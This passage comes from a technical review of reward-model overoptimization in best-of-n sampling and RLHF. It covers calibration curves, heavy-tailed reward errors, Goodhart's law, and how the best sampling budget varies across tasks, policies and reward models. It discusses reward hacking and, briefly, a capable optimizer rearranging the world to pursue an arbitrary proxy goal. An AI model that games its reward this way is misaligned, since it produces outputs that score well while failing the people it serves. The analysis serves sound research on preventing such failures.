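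The evaluation set was also too small to answer the question for each task separately. It had 43 coding prompts, 14 mathematics prompts and 8 creative-writing prompts, and most of the others had no topic label. Gold rewards were not normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined; all four had a longer tail on the low side, especially the creative-writing prompt. If the high side is correspondingly short, there are fewer exceptional responses to find with a large budget than the theory assumes.

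### Why the theory predicts a plateau and not a fall

The proxy in the proof is better than any real reward model. It scores each response by its posterior mean, the expected gold reward given all the comparisons. A response that has won a single comparison scores a little above μ, and one that appears in no comparisons scores exactly μ.

For any policy that relies on a posterior-mean proxy, expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward. The scores already account for luck, so the top-scored response is on average exactly as good as its score, and there is no winner's curse. Raising the budget K can't reduce the expected proxy reward, because the policy used at the smaller budget is still allowed. Gold reward therefore rises with K and levels off once the data can't support further gains. The theorem doesn't imply that a larger budget risks overoptimization, though the warning is reasonable.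 With this proxy, stopping near log(pM) would save compute but wouldn't protect quality.

True quality can fall only if the proxy has some fault that the theory leaves out, such as a spurious feature that earns reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that such a feature can lower true quality as optimization strengthens.

The answer also depends on what happens when a policy optimizes a proxy that contains no information. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, every response has the same expected reward before the comparisons come in, so a policy that optimizes a meaningless score still gets μ on average, the same as one that doesn't optimize. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that acting without information is fairly safe and that optimizing a meaningless objective is disastrous. In their example, a robot with random, untrained controls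 falls over and lies still, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Under this assumption, a capable agent with too little information about the true reward does worse than one that doesn't optimize.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will beat no optimization, however little information designers can provide about the true reward. The result doesn't determine how much optimization that is.

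Best-of-n is closer to the first model, since a random choice among its candidates has average quality. Reinforcement learning can move beyond the reference policy's usual responses to regions where most text may be bad. Poor data coverage could therefore be more dangerous in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, even if it limits the useful gain in both.

### How uneven is preference data?

Open preference datasets concentrate on a few kinds of task. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of four general datasets into categories. Requests for information made up 37–51% of each dataset and mathematics up to 29%. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning accounted for 2–6% each.

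The imbalance is larger within categories. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains about 40,000 human-labeled comparisons, of which 8,857 concern code. Python accounts for 38.2% of the code comparisons and Bash for 1.0%. In the multilingual part, 30.2% of comparisons are in Chinese and 2.1% in Indonesian. If comparisons in one programming language provided no information about another, Bash's budget under the law would be 3.6 nats lower than Python's, or an n about 38 times smaller.

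In practice a good deal carries over, so these counts exaggerate the differences in effective coverage. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on the same number of comparisons (M = 10,000) from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback was 82.2% accurate. The model trained on SHP, a dataset of online forum posts, was 78.4% accurate, and the models trained on the two datasets that emphasize safety were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate.

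Pukdee and colleagues attribute part of the gap to connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test responses. When connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still rank the test responses differently. Both safety datasets had much lower connectivity to UltraFeedback than SHP did. But SHP also had higher connectivity than UltraFeedback's own training data, and the model trained on UltraFeedback was still more accurate because its scores for good and bad responses differed more. So p would have to depend on more than coverage.

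Some transfers lose much more accuracy than these, and others lose none. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer3 that was 79.3% accurate on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. On Anthropic's helpfulness data it was only 61.0% accurate, compared with 72.6% for a model trained on that data. Across all their pairs of datasets, training on a dataset other than the target lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points. On one safety dataset, however, a model trained on a different safety dataset was more accurate than the model trained on the target (96.5% versus 89.3%). The datasets differ in response length and labeling rules as well as topic, so topic alone can't explain these results.

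Selecting from several responses can widen the gap in accuracy. Le and colleagues also had reward models pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, this time with models trained on labels from a weaker reward model. Those trained on UltraFeedback found the best response 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% and 44.2% for those trained on two other datasets. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, the best conventional reward model was about 7 points less accurate on reasoning than on chat when comparing pairs, and about 14 points less accurate when picking the best of a set.

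These studies measured accuracy and did not track gold reward as optimization increased, so they can't confirm that the peak moves with the logarithm of coverage. They also suggest that a budget based only on M and p leaves out knowledge from a model's original training. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), general-purpose language models acting as judges outperformed most reward models trained on preference data. *LegalRewardBench* suggests that good legal preference data is scarce and that general preferences hardly transfer to law. The language models presumably learned a lot about law in their original training.

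On subjective writing, conventional reward models in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) agreed with people's preferences only 52.7% of the time, and the accuracy of individual models ranged from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre. A posterior-mean proxy with no relevant data would be right about half the time, so missing data alone can't explain a score of 18.2%. A model that scores this low has learned something wrong for the genre. Best-of-n would then tend to pick the worse response even at n = 2, so the right budget would be n = 1 no matter how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

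## Why does the peak fall at one budget rather than another?

Gold reward falls when the responses at the very top of the reward model's ranking are worse than those slightly lower. For best-of-n, the budget at which this happens depends on how close to the top the bad responses sit and on how much selection was still improving gold reward among the rest. The peak can therefore fall at very different budgets on two tasks even if the reward model is equally accurate on both. Some kinds of error produce no peak, but a curve that is still rising doesn't prove that the reward model has only errors of that kind.

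### Gold reward along the ranking

The proxy reward ranks all the responses a policy might give to one prompt. As before, u is the fraction of these responses that a given response outscores. The calibration curve Q(u) is the average gold reward of the responses at that point in the ranking. Q rises from one end to the other if the reward model ranks responses perfectly, and is flat at μ, the average gold reward of all responses, if its scores are unrelated to gold reward.

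Let V(n) be the expected gold reward of best-of-n. The winner's u has the density n·u^(n−1) used earlier for the KL divergence, because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower and any of the n could win. So

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

V(n) is a weighted average of Q, and increasing n shifts the weight toward u = 1. When n is large, the winner comes from the top 1/n of responses about 63% of the time and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time, so V(n) depends mostly on roughly the top 1/n of the ranking. At n = 64, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1%.

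Gui and colleagues, who base their analysis on this identity, point out that V depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't move the peak. Ordinary measures of reward-model quality can therefore also miss the part of the ranking that matters. If a reward model goes wrong only in the top 1% of responses, only about 2% of randomly chosen pairs include an affected response, so its accuracy on pairs barely changes.

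They propose instead measuring the tail excess, which is the average gold reward of the top-scored responses (for example, the top 1%) minus μ. If it is negative, the top-scored responses are worse on average than randomly chosen ones.

### What one more draw adds

The same identity gives the value of one more draw:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the rise or fall of Q at u. A new draw changes the result only if it outscores the best response so far. The winner then moves up the ranking, and gold reward changes by however much Q rises or falls along the way. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the move crosses u, meaning that the first n draws all fall below u and the new one lands above it. This probability is highest at u = n/(n + 1). Going from 9 draws to 10 therefore depends mostly on the slope of Q around the 90th percentile, and going from 99 to 100 on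 the slope around the 99th.

V never falls if Q never falls, and it has at most one peak if Q rises to a single peak and then declines. Each extra draw multiplies the weight at u by another factor of u, which shrinks the weights low in the ranking faster than those near the top. Q declines in the upper part of the ranking, so that part's share of the total keeps growing, and once another draw stops helping, no further draws help.

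Gui and colleagues proved more generally that the curve of V can't have more turning points than Q. It can have fewer, for example when Q rises from 0 to 0.2 over the lowest-ranked fifth of responses and then falls steadily back to 0. Q has a peak in this case, but V drops from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.08 at n = 2 and keeps falling, so the best budget is n = 1, which means no selection.

### How the size of a defect sets the peak

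A simple example shows how the peak depends on the position of the bad responses. Suppose Q(u) = u everywhere except in the top fraction δ of the ranking, where the responses are worthless and Q is 0. The integral then runs only up to 1 − δ, which gives

V(n) = n/(n + 1) · (1 − δ)^(n+1).

The first factor is what a flawless ranking would achieve, and the second accounts for the loss from the defect. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at n(n + 1) = −1/ln(1 − δ), or roughly n = 1/√δ.

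| Worthless top fraction δ | Best n | Gold reward at the best n | Budget at which selection becomes worse than random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0.49 | 7 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | 69 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 0.94 | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99 or 100 | 0.98 | about 6,900 |

The peak comes long before most winners are worthless. With a 1% defect, it falls at n = 9 or 10, when fewer than 10% of winners come from the defective part. It comes this early because the gain from the healthy part shrinks quickly as n grows. An extra draw raises gold reward by about 1/n² through the healthy part and lowers it by about δ, the size of the defect, through the defective part. The two effects balance near n = 1/√δ, so a defect 100 times smaller moves the peak out by a factor of only 10.

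The peak also depends on how much selection can still improve the response. Suppose most responses to a task are already good, so that Q(u) = 0.8 + 0.2u, again with a worthless top 1%. The best budget is then 4. The defect is the same size as before, but selection can add less, so the defect outweighs the gain at a smaller budget.

Tail excess depends on the size of the top fraction it covers. In the first example with δ = 1%, it is −0.49 for the top 1% and +0.37 for the top eighth. The top eighth corresponds to budgets of around 8, where selection still helps. A team that plans to use n = 100 would need to look at the top 1%.

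### Can there be more than one peak?

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that gold reward either changes in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It applies to any selection method with a single setting, such as n, under three assumptions:

- Raising the setting shifts probability consistently toward higher-ranked responses, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with u.
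- The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting also rises with u.
- Gold reward is bounded.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions if the scores have no ties and n can take any positive real value. The ratio of the densities for budgets m and n is (m/n)·u^(m−n), and the derivative of the log density is 1/n + log u. Both rise with u when m is larger than n.

That leaves the four shapes described earlier, which Khalaf and colleagues tell apart by the slope of Q at its two ends:

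| Shape of the gold-reward curve | Q at the lowest scores | Q at the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rising | rising |
| Reward hacking (a peak) | rising | falling |
| Reward grokking (a dip, then a recovery) | falling | rising |
| Immediate decline | falling | falling |

However, the theorem needs the further condition that Q itself has at most one turning point. Its proof applies a result about sign changes that holds for a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

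Average gold reward over a mixture of two tasks can have two turning points even when each task has at most one. Suppose that on the first task, Q(u) = u except in the top 10%, where it is 0. On the second, the policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and the reward model always ranks correct answers first. If the two tasks are equally common, average gold reward rises to 0.26 at n = 3, falls to 0.14 at n = 23, and then climbs to 0.32 by n = 100. A team that tuned n on this mixture and stopped at the first decline would settle on 3 draws, which is right for the first task but too few to help much on the second.

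The slopes at the two ends also don't determine whether the first extra draw helps. In the earlier example where Q peaked at the lowest-ranked fifth, the table would predict a peak, but V fell from the first extra draw. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that going from one draw to two helps exactly when a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Ordinary pairwise accuracy therefore determines whether selection helps at first, but whether it keeps helping depends on the top of the ranking.

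### Which errors produce a peak?

If proxy reward equals bounded gold reward plus an independent error, a very high proxy score can come from an unusually good response or an unusually large error. Gui and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer.

For example, let half of all responses be correct, with gold reward 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A correct response needs an error of s − 1 to reach a score of s, while an incorrect one needs an error of s. If p is the density of the error, the odds that a response with score s is correct are p(s − 1) to p(s). The following probabilities come from that formula, with each error distribution at its standard scale:

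| Proxy score s | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, each additional unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so an extreme score is strong evidence of a correct response. Gold reward therefore keeps improving with n, though slowly. Laplace errors have exponential tails, where each additional unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor. Every score above 1 is then equally strong evidence of a correct response, so gold reward levels off and extra draws waste compute without lowering it.

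The tails of Student's t distribution are heavy, meaning they shrink more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about the response, and Q returns to the average μ. If any budget does better than random choice, some finite budget must therefore be best. Fewer degrees of freedom make the tails heavier and the peak earlier. For this example, Gui and colleagues calculated a best budget of 5 draws with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3 degrees, and 22–24 with 5.

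They also found that if the log of the error density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, Q never falls, whatever the distribution of gold reward. For any other independent error, some two-valued gold reward makes Q fall somewhere.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure. They distinguish a weak form, in which over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Independent heavy-tailed errors eventually make selection useless because gold reward returns to average, so a team that goes past the peak still loses what it had gained.

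### When errors depend on quality

A reward model's errors may well be larger for some kinds of response than for others, and then even Gaussian errors can make gold reward decline. Gui and colleagues proved that if the spread of the error varies with gold reward, best-of-n converges to the level of gold reward at which the spread is greatest. If the spread is greatest for bad responses, best-of-n with a large enough n does worse than picking a response at random. This happens because, at a very high score s, differences in spread affect the log-likelihood in proportion to s², while differences in gold reward affect it only in proportion to s.

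Yano and colleagues worked out the right-or-wrong case. Suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect responses are both normally distributed, and that correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. At small budgets the higher average wins, and at large budgets the greater spread does. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

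This formula approximates the budget at which the lead changes, and the best budget may be somewhat different. It still shows how sensitive the turnover is to the gap in standard deviations. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the means still differ by 1 but the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. Two tasks on which a reward model behaves quite similarly could therefore have turnovers at budgets hundreds of times apart.

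Dependence between the error and gold reward can also change the effect of heavy tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a case in which large errors occur mainly when gold reward is low. As the proxy score rises, expected gold reward falls to its minimum rather than just to its average. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which reverses the usual pattern. But this comparison holds the proxy score fixed, and a lighter tail makes any given high score rarer. The difference mostly disappears when optimization is measured in draws, because in the paper's example the average gold reward of the top 1/n of responses is approximately 1/n for large n, however heavy the tail.

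### Tests on simulated data

Gui and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating all 162 combinations of three distributions of gold reward, nine types of error and six correlations between proxy and gold reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each combination, they simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a decline only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

Of the 54 combinations with uniformly distributed gold reward, which match the theory's assumptions, 24 showed a decline in gold reward. All 24 had Student's t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, and these errors caused a decline at every correlation. Gaussian and Laplace errors never caused one. With t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, gold reward was still rising at n = 512. Under the theory it must eventually return to average, but the return is too slow to appear by then.

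With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation between the reward model's scores and gold reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced the later drop in gold reward from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. A more accurate reward model therefore allows a larger budget, but gold reward still peaks and then falls if the model's errors have the same heavy tail.

The results were more mixed for the other two distributions of gold reward. When gold reward had only two values, it declined in 28 of 54 combinations. When it was normally distributed, it declined in only 17. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the highest scores can come from exceptionally good responses as well as from exceptionally large errors.

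In 12 further combinations, the spread of a Gaussian error depended on gold reward. In the six where good responses had the most variable scores, gold reward was highest at n = 512. In the six where bad responses had the most variable scores, gold reward clearly declined after a peak in four, and the peak moved from 4 to 6, 12 and 32 draws as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8. In the worst case, the response selected at n = 512 was worse than a random one. Gold reward declined even in the case that peaked at 32 draws, where the reward model ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

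These simulations mostly confirm theorems under the theorems' own assumptions. They are more informative about when the peak occurs, because the theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, while developers use budgets in the tens or hundreds. The simulations can't establish which kind of error real reward models have.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

The tails of the error distribution also matter in reinforcement learning. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time, but occasionally gives a response with an extremely high proxy reward.

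Suppose the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t², so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand raises average proxy reward by about 2, for only about 0.006 nats of KL divergence. The other 99.9% of its responses are no better than before, so gold reward hardly changes. If a policy gains proxy reward this way, a limit on KL divergence can't ensure that gold reward rises too. The theorem proves that such policies exist but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

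If errors are independent and Gaussian and gold reward has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy improve gold reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses written by a chat model, the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequences were so improbable that using them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised average proxy reward by only about 0.02.

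Light tails make it harder to explain why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization at all. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors depend on quality, although they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. They give an example in which gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy is correct on average at every level of gold reward. The error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 for responses within one standard deviation of the mean, and zero for the rest. As in best-of-n, the highest scores go almost entirely to the responses with the most variable scores, which here are the mediocre ones, so optimization ends with average quality.

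### What differs between tasks

The correlation between proxy and gold reward, the most familiar measure of a reward model, can't by itself show where gold reward peaks. If gold reward and error are jointly normal, expected gold reward is linear in the proxy score whatever the correlation, so it has no peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyzed this case and found that gold reward keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does.

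Once something else has made Q turn, correlation helps determine how far up the ranking the turn occurs, as in the simulations with heavy-tailed errors. But when the errors are already large compared with the range of gold reward, changing their size has little effect. In the right-or-wrong example with Student's t errors, tripling the scale of the error mainly changed the height of the peak and left the best budget almost unchanged. The shape of the tail determined where the peak was.

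To predict whether chat and code can share a budget, a team would need to compare the highest-scored responses on each task. The peak depends on what share of these responses is bad, whether bad responses have more variable scores than good ones, and how much gold reward still rises at scores just below those of the defective responses. Code could peak early because some incorrect programs look polished and score very highly, even if the reward model separates most good and bad programs well. Chat could peak early for a different reason, such as most replies already being good.

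The peak can differ even when the task and reward model are the same. The responses being ranked come from a particular policy, so a new policy can change which responses rank highest.

### Why a rising curve can't rule out a later peak

Suppose one response in 100,000 contains a worthless phrase to which the reward model always gives its highest score. Picking the highest-scoring of n responses would select one with the phrase about 0.03% of the time at n = 32, which is too rare to notice, and 63% of the time at n = 100,000. A test of 16,000 responses, 32 for each of 500 prompts, would have an 85% chance of not including the phrase at all.

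Gui and colleagues proved this in general. If two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of gold reward. So for any pool size and any margin of error, a second calibration curve exists that matches the measured one within that margin up to the pool size, but whose gold reward later returns to average. Adding prompts makes the measured part of the curve more precise but doesn't extend it to larger budgets.

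This limit also applies to fitted equations. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n equation extrapolated well for their reward models and prompts, but on another task the reward model could have a defect too rare to affect the fit. Coste and colleagues' results with clean labels rule out a substantial decline by n = 12,500 but not one at 100,000.

A measured decline doesn't guarantee that larger budgets are worse. In the mixture of an easily exploited task and a hard problem, gold reward fell until n = 23 and then rose above its first peak. With only 20 responses per prompt, the recovery would not have been visible. Measurements on 32 responses per prompt can justify a choice only among budgets up to 32, so a team that wants to use 200 draws needs at least 200 responses per prompt.

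## How far does the peak move between tasks and between prompts?

In best-of-n sampling, researchers have found the best n to be as low as 1, while in one setup gold reward had barely fallen at n = 12,500. In the widest comparison so far, drawing 32 samples did no clear harm on four of five tasks with any of 13 reward models. On the fifth, a coding task, the best n for some reward models was one or two. But the type of task explains only part of the spread, since changing the reward model, the policy or even the format of the reward model's input can move the peak as far as changing the task.

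### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues made this comparison using responses published by Frick and colleagues, with 32 responses to each of about 500 prompts per task. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), instruction following (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+). The responses came from four policies, Llama 3 8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The reward models had between 1.8 billion and 340 billion parameters.

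The tail excess of the four highest-scored responses out of 32 was negative in six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all six of them on MBPP+. The tail excess and the loss below are in percentage points of correct programs.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
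| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only one of the 65 combinations, the one with Eurus, passed a strict statistical test for a rise followed by a fall. With Starling 7B, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron, any n above 1 was harmful. The evidence for the other two is weaker.

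The table fits Yano and colleagues' result that ordinary pairwise accuracy determines whether a second draw helps. The four reward models with accuracy below 50% did best with no selection, and the two just above 50% did best with two draws. All six were close to chance or worse at judging code, rather than good judges with a rare defect at the top of their rankings, so an ordinary accuracy test on code would have revealed the problem.

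The other seven reward models had no negative tail on MBPP+, so code doesn't always need a tiny budget. Starling 34B and InternLM2 20B were among the seven, although smaller versions of both failed. But Nemotron also failed, despite being the largest of the 13.

The incorrect programs that these six reward models scored highest looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to be valid Python, include a description of the function and have prose around the code. They were less likely to contain repeated examples or checks. Gui and colleagues present these only as correlations.

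On the other four tasks, none of the 52 combinations had a negative tail excess or a clear rise and fall. This is the best available evidence for a shared budget. A team whose assistant handled only mathematics, science, general knowledge and instruction following could have used 32 draws on all four, with any of these reward models, without clear harm. The method could detect failures on these tasks, because a deliberately shallow scorer that favors verbosity had a negative tail excess on all five tasks.

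When Gui and colleagues looked at only the top two of 32 responses, one combination on GPQA also became negative. Their test for a rise and fall can miss moderate losses, such as Skywork's 4.3-point loss on MBPP+. The four tasks may also peak at different points above 32 responses, or level off at different points below 32.

### Different policies on the same task

The MBPP+ results are averages over four policies, and they differed between policies even with the same reward model. When Eurus scored programs written by Llama 3 8B, the tail excess was +13.0 points, and accuracy fell by only 1.1 points between its peak and n = 32. When Eurus scored programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the tail excess was −12.7 points, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points.

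The tail excess of the other five reward models in the table also changed sign from one policy to another. A team that measured a safe budget on one policy's programs could therefore lose many correct answers by using that budget with another policy, even one that writes better programs on average.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policies of two sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Both of their policies belonged to the GPT-3 family and had learned from the same human demonstrations, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, while the four policies here came from four developers. The location of the peak may depend much more on the kinds of mistakes a policy makes than on its size.

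### A peak that moved with the input format

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test with larger pools. Qwen2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school word problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored the same answers twice, first with the question and then without it. Since the answers never changed, any shift in the peak between the two formats had to come from changes in the reward model's ranking. The table gives the best budget in each condition, up to the maximum of 256.

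| Reward model | MATH-500, with question | MATH-500, answer only | GSM8K, with question | GSM8K, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 1B | 24 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 160 | 256 | 12 | 12 |
| Skywork V2 4B | 256 | 256 | 24 | 32 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 64 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

Only one of these 16 conditions had a statistically clear fall in accuracy. In that condition, Tulu was given only the answers to MATH-500. Its peak moved from n = 64 to n = 4, and accuracy dropped 6.0 points from there to n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The tail excess of its top 1% of answers fell from +5.4 to −3.1 points.

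With the question included, all four reward models peaked earlier on GSM8K than on MATH-500, by a factor of between 2 and 13, but the curves were so flat that the peak locations mean little. Across these eight conditions, the largest estimated loss from the peak to n = 256 was 0.7 points, and the upper end of the widest interval was 2.8. A single budget of 256 would therefore have worked well for both tasks, apart from the compute it requires.

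A flat peak is also hard to locate. For Tulu on MATH-500 with the question included, the exact calculation gave a peak at 68, while estimates from smoothed versions of the same data ranged from 6 to 45. In the answer-only condition, where accuracy did fall, every method gave 3 or 4. A large gap between two reported peaks is therefore weak evidence that the true peaks differ, unless gold reward clearly falls after at least one of them.

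The controls don't support the obvious explanation for Tulu's early peak, that a reward model can't judge an answer without the question. On GSM8K, removing the question caused no clear fall. On MATH-500, Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a fixed note saying it had been omitted, which kept the usual conversation format. Tulu's peak was then at 96, later than with the real question, and the fall afterward was only 0.8 points, within the range of chance. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, the peak moved to 16, again without a clear fall.

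The answer-only condition also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas a reward model normally scores an assistant's reply to a user. Gui and colleagues call this change of role an important confound, though they didn't test it separately. Skywork 4B responded differently. Its accuracy was still rising at 256 with the answer alone and with the omitted question, but with wrong questions it peaked at 8 and then fell by 2.3 points, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

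A formatting mistake in a team's scoring code could change the right budget by a factor of 16, even with the same task, policy and reward model. The errors also differed from those on MBPP+. In Tulu's failing condition, the highest-scored answers were slightly shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final answer, so a length penalty that helped with code could have made this case worse.

### Why other studies find more declines

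Gold reward peaked and then fell much more often in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which tested best-of-n up to n = 1,024. For GSM8K, MATH and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in the MMLU benchmark, the paper used three policies with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion, and 4,096 responses per prompt. For the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, it used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and took the gold reward from a larger reward model. Accuracy or gold reward rose with n at first, but best-of-n consistently overoptimized at large n.

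The best amount of caution varied with the combination of task and models. On MMLU with a Llama policy and reward model, Hsu and colleagues' adaptive method did about as well as plain best-of-n. On GSM8K with a Gemma policy and reward model, it behaved like a much more conservative rule.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports best-of-n accuracy on three tasks with the same policy, Llama 3.2 3B, and the same small reward model, OASST. Between its peak and n = 512 draws, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, a loss of about a tenth. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500, about a quarter, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, about nine-tenths.

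These figures show how much the damage differs between tasks, but not the budgets at which accuracy peaked. The 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is probably worse than guessing, because many of its questions offer only a few options. One likely reason for such low accuracy is that the highest-scored responses often failed to state an answer in the required form. In an example that Yu and colleagues examined, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 for a GSM8K problem was long, wrong and not in the required format.

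The range of budgets explains some of the disagreement with Gui and colleagues, whose results on the four safe tasks stop at 32 draws. It is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement on GSM8K, where their pools went up to 256.

Their stricter statistical test can't explain the difference on GSM8K either. With the question included, their intervals were only about ±1 percentage point, so a fall of nearly 8 points, like the one with OASST, would have been obvious.

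Weaker reward models probably contribute. OASST has about 1.4 billion parameters and dates from 2023, while three of the four reward models in the controlled test came from a 2025 series. But one of those three, Skywork V2 1B, appears in both studies. Yu and colleagues saw its GSM8K accuracy rise and then fall, whereas Gui and colleagues measured a loss of 0.7 points by n = 256, too small to distinguish from chance. The studies' largest budgets differed only by a factor of two, so a more likely cause is the policy, which was Llama 3.2 3B in one study and Qwen2.5 7B in the other.

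Sampling settings could matter too. Gui and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words at each step. Hsu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and excluded nothing, to make the responses more varied. This produces more strange responses, and if a reward model overrates some of them, it will rank them at the top. Hsu and colleagues also cut responses off at 512 tokens, half the limit Gui and colleagues used. No experiment has varied these settings one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

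### One set of prompts, very different peaks

The peak can move far even when the task stays the same, as results on AlpacaFarm show. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues saw hardly any decline in gold reward by n = 12,500. Hsu and colleagues closely followed that setup, with a policy of the same size and a similar gold model, but used ready-made reward models that other groups had trained on other data. Their gold reward fell before n = 1,024. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues had earlier found on AlpacaFarm that performance got worse above n = 16 when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

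On roughly the same kind of prompt, the peak was near 16, somewhere below 1,024, or so late that it was barely visible at 12,500. Most of this difference seems to come from how the reward model was trained. A team that replaces its reward model will therefore probably need to measure its budgets again, even if its mix of tasks stays the same.

Rules of thumb fit this evidence poorly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the useful limit at about 64 to 256 draws, after which errors in the reward model make accuracy level off or fall. Some measured peaks fall in that range, but the worst cases on MBPP+ peaked at 1 or 2 draws, and Coste and colleagues' setup went far past 256 without overoptimization.

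### Difficulty and language

Harder tasks don't consistently peak earlier. In the controlled test, all four reward models peaked later on the harder MATH-500 problems than on GSM8K, although this is tentative because the curves are flat. But with OASST, the harder tasks lost a much larger share of their peak accuracy.

Difficulty could plausibly move the peak in either direction. A hard task leaves selection more room for improvement, which favors a larger budget, but the reward model may also be worse at recognizing a correct solution, which favors a smaller one. The peak depends on which effect is stronger for the reward model in use. A rule such as "use fewer draws on hard problems" could therefore be wrong half the time.

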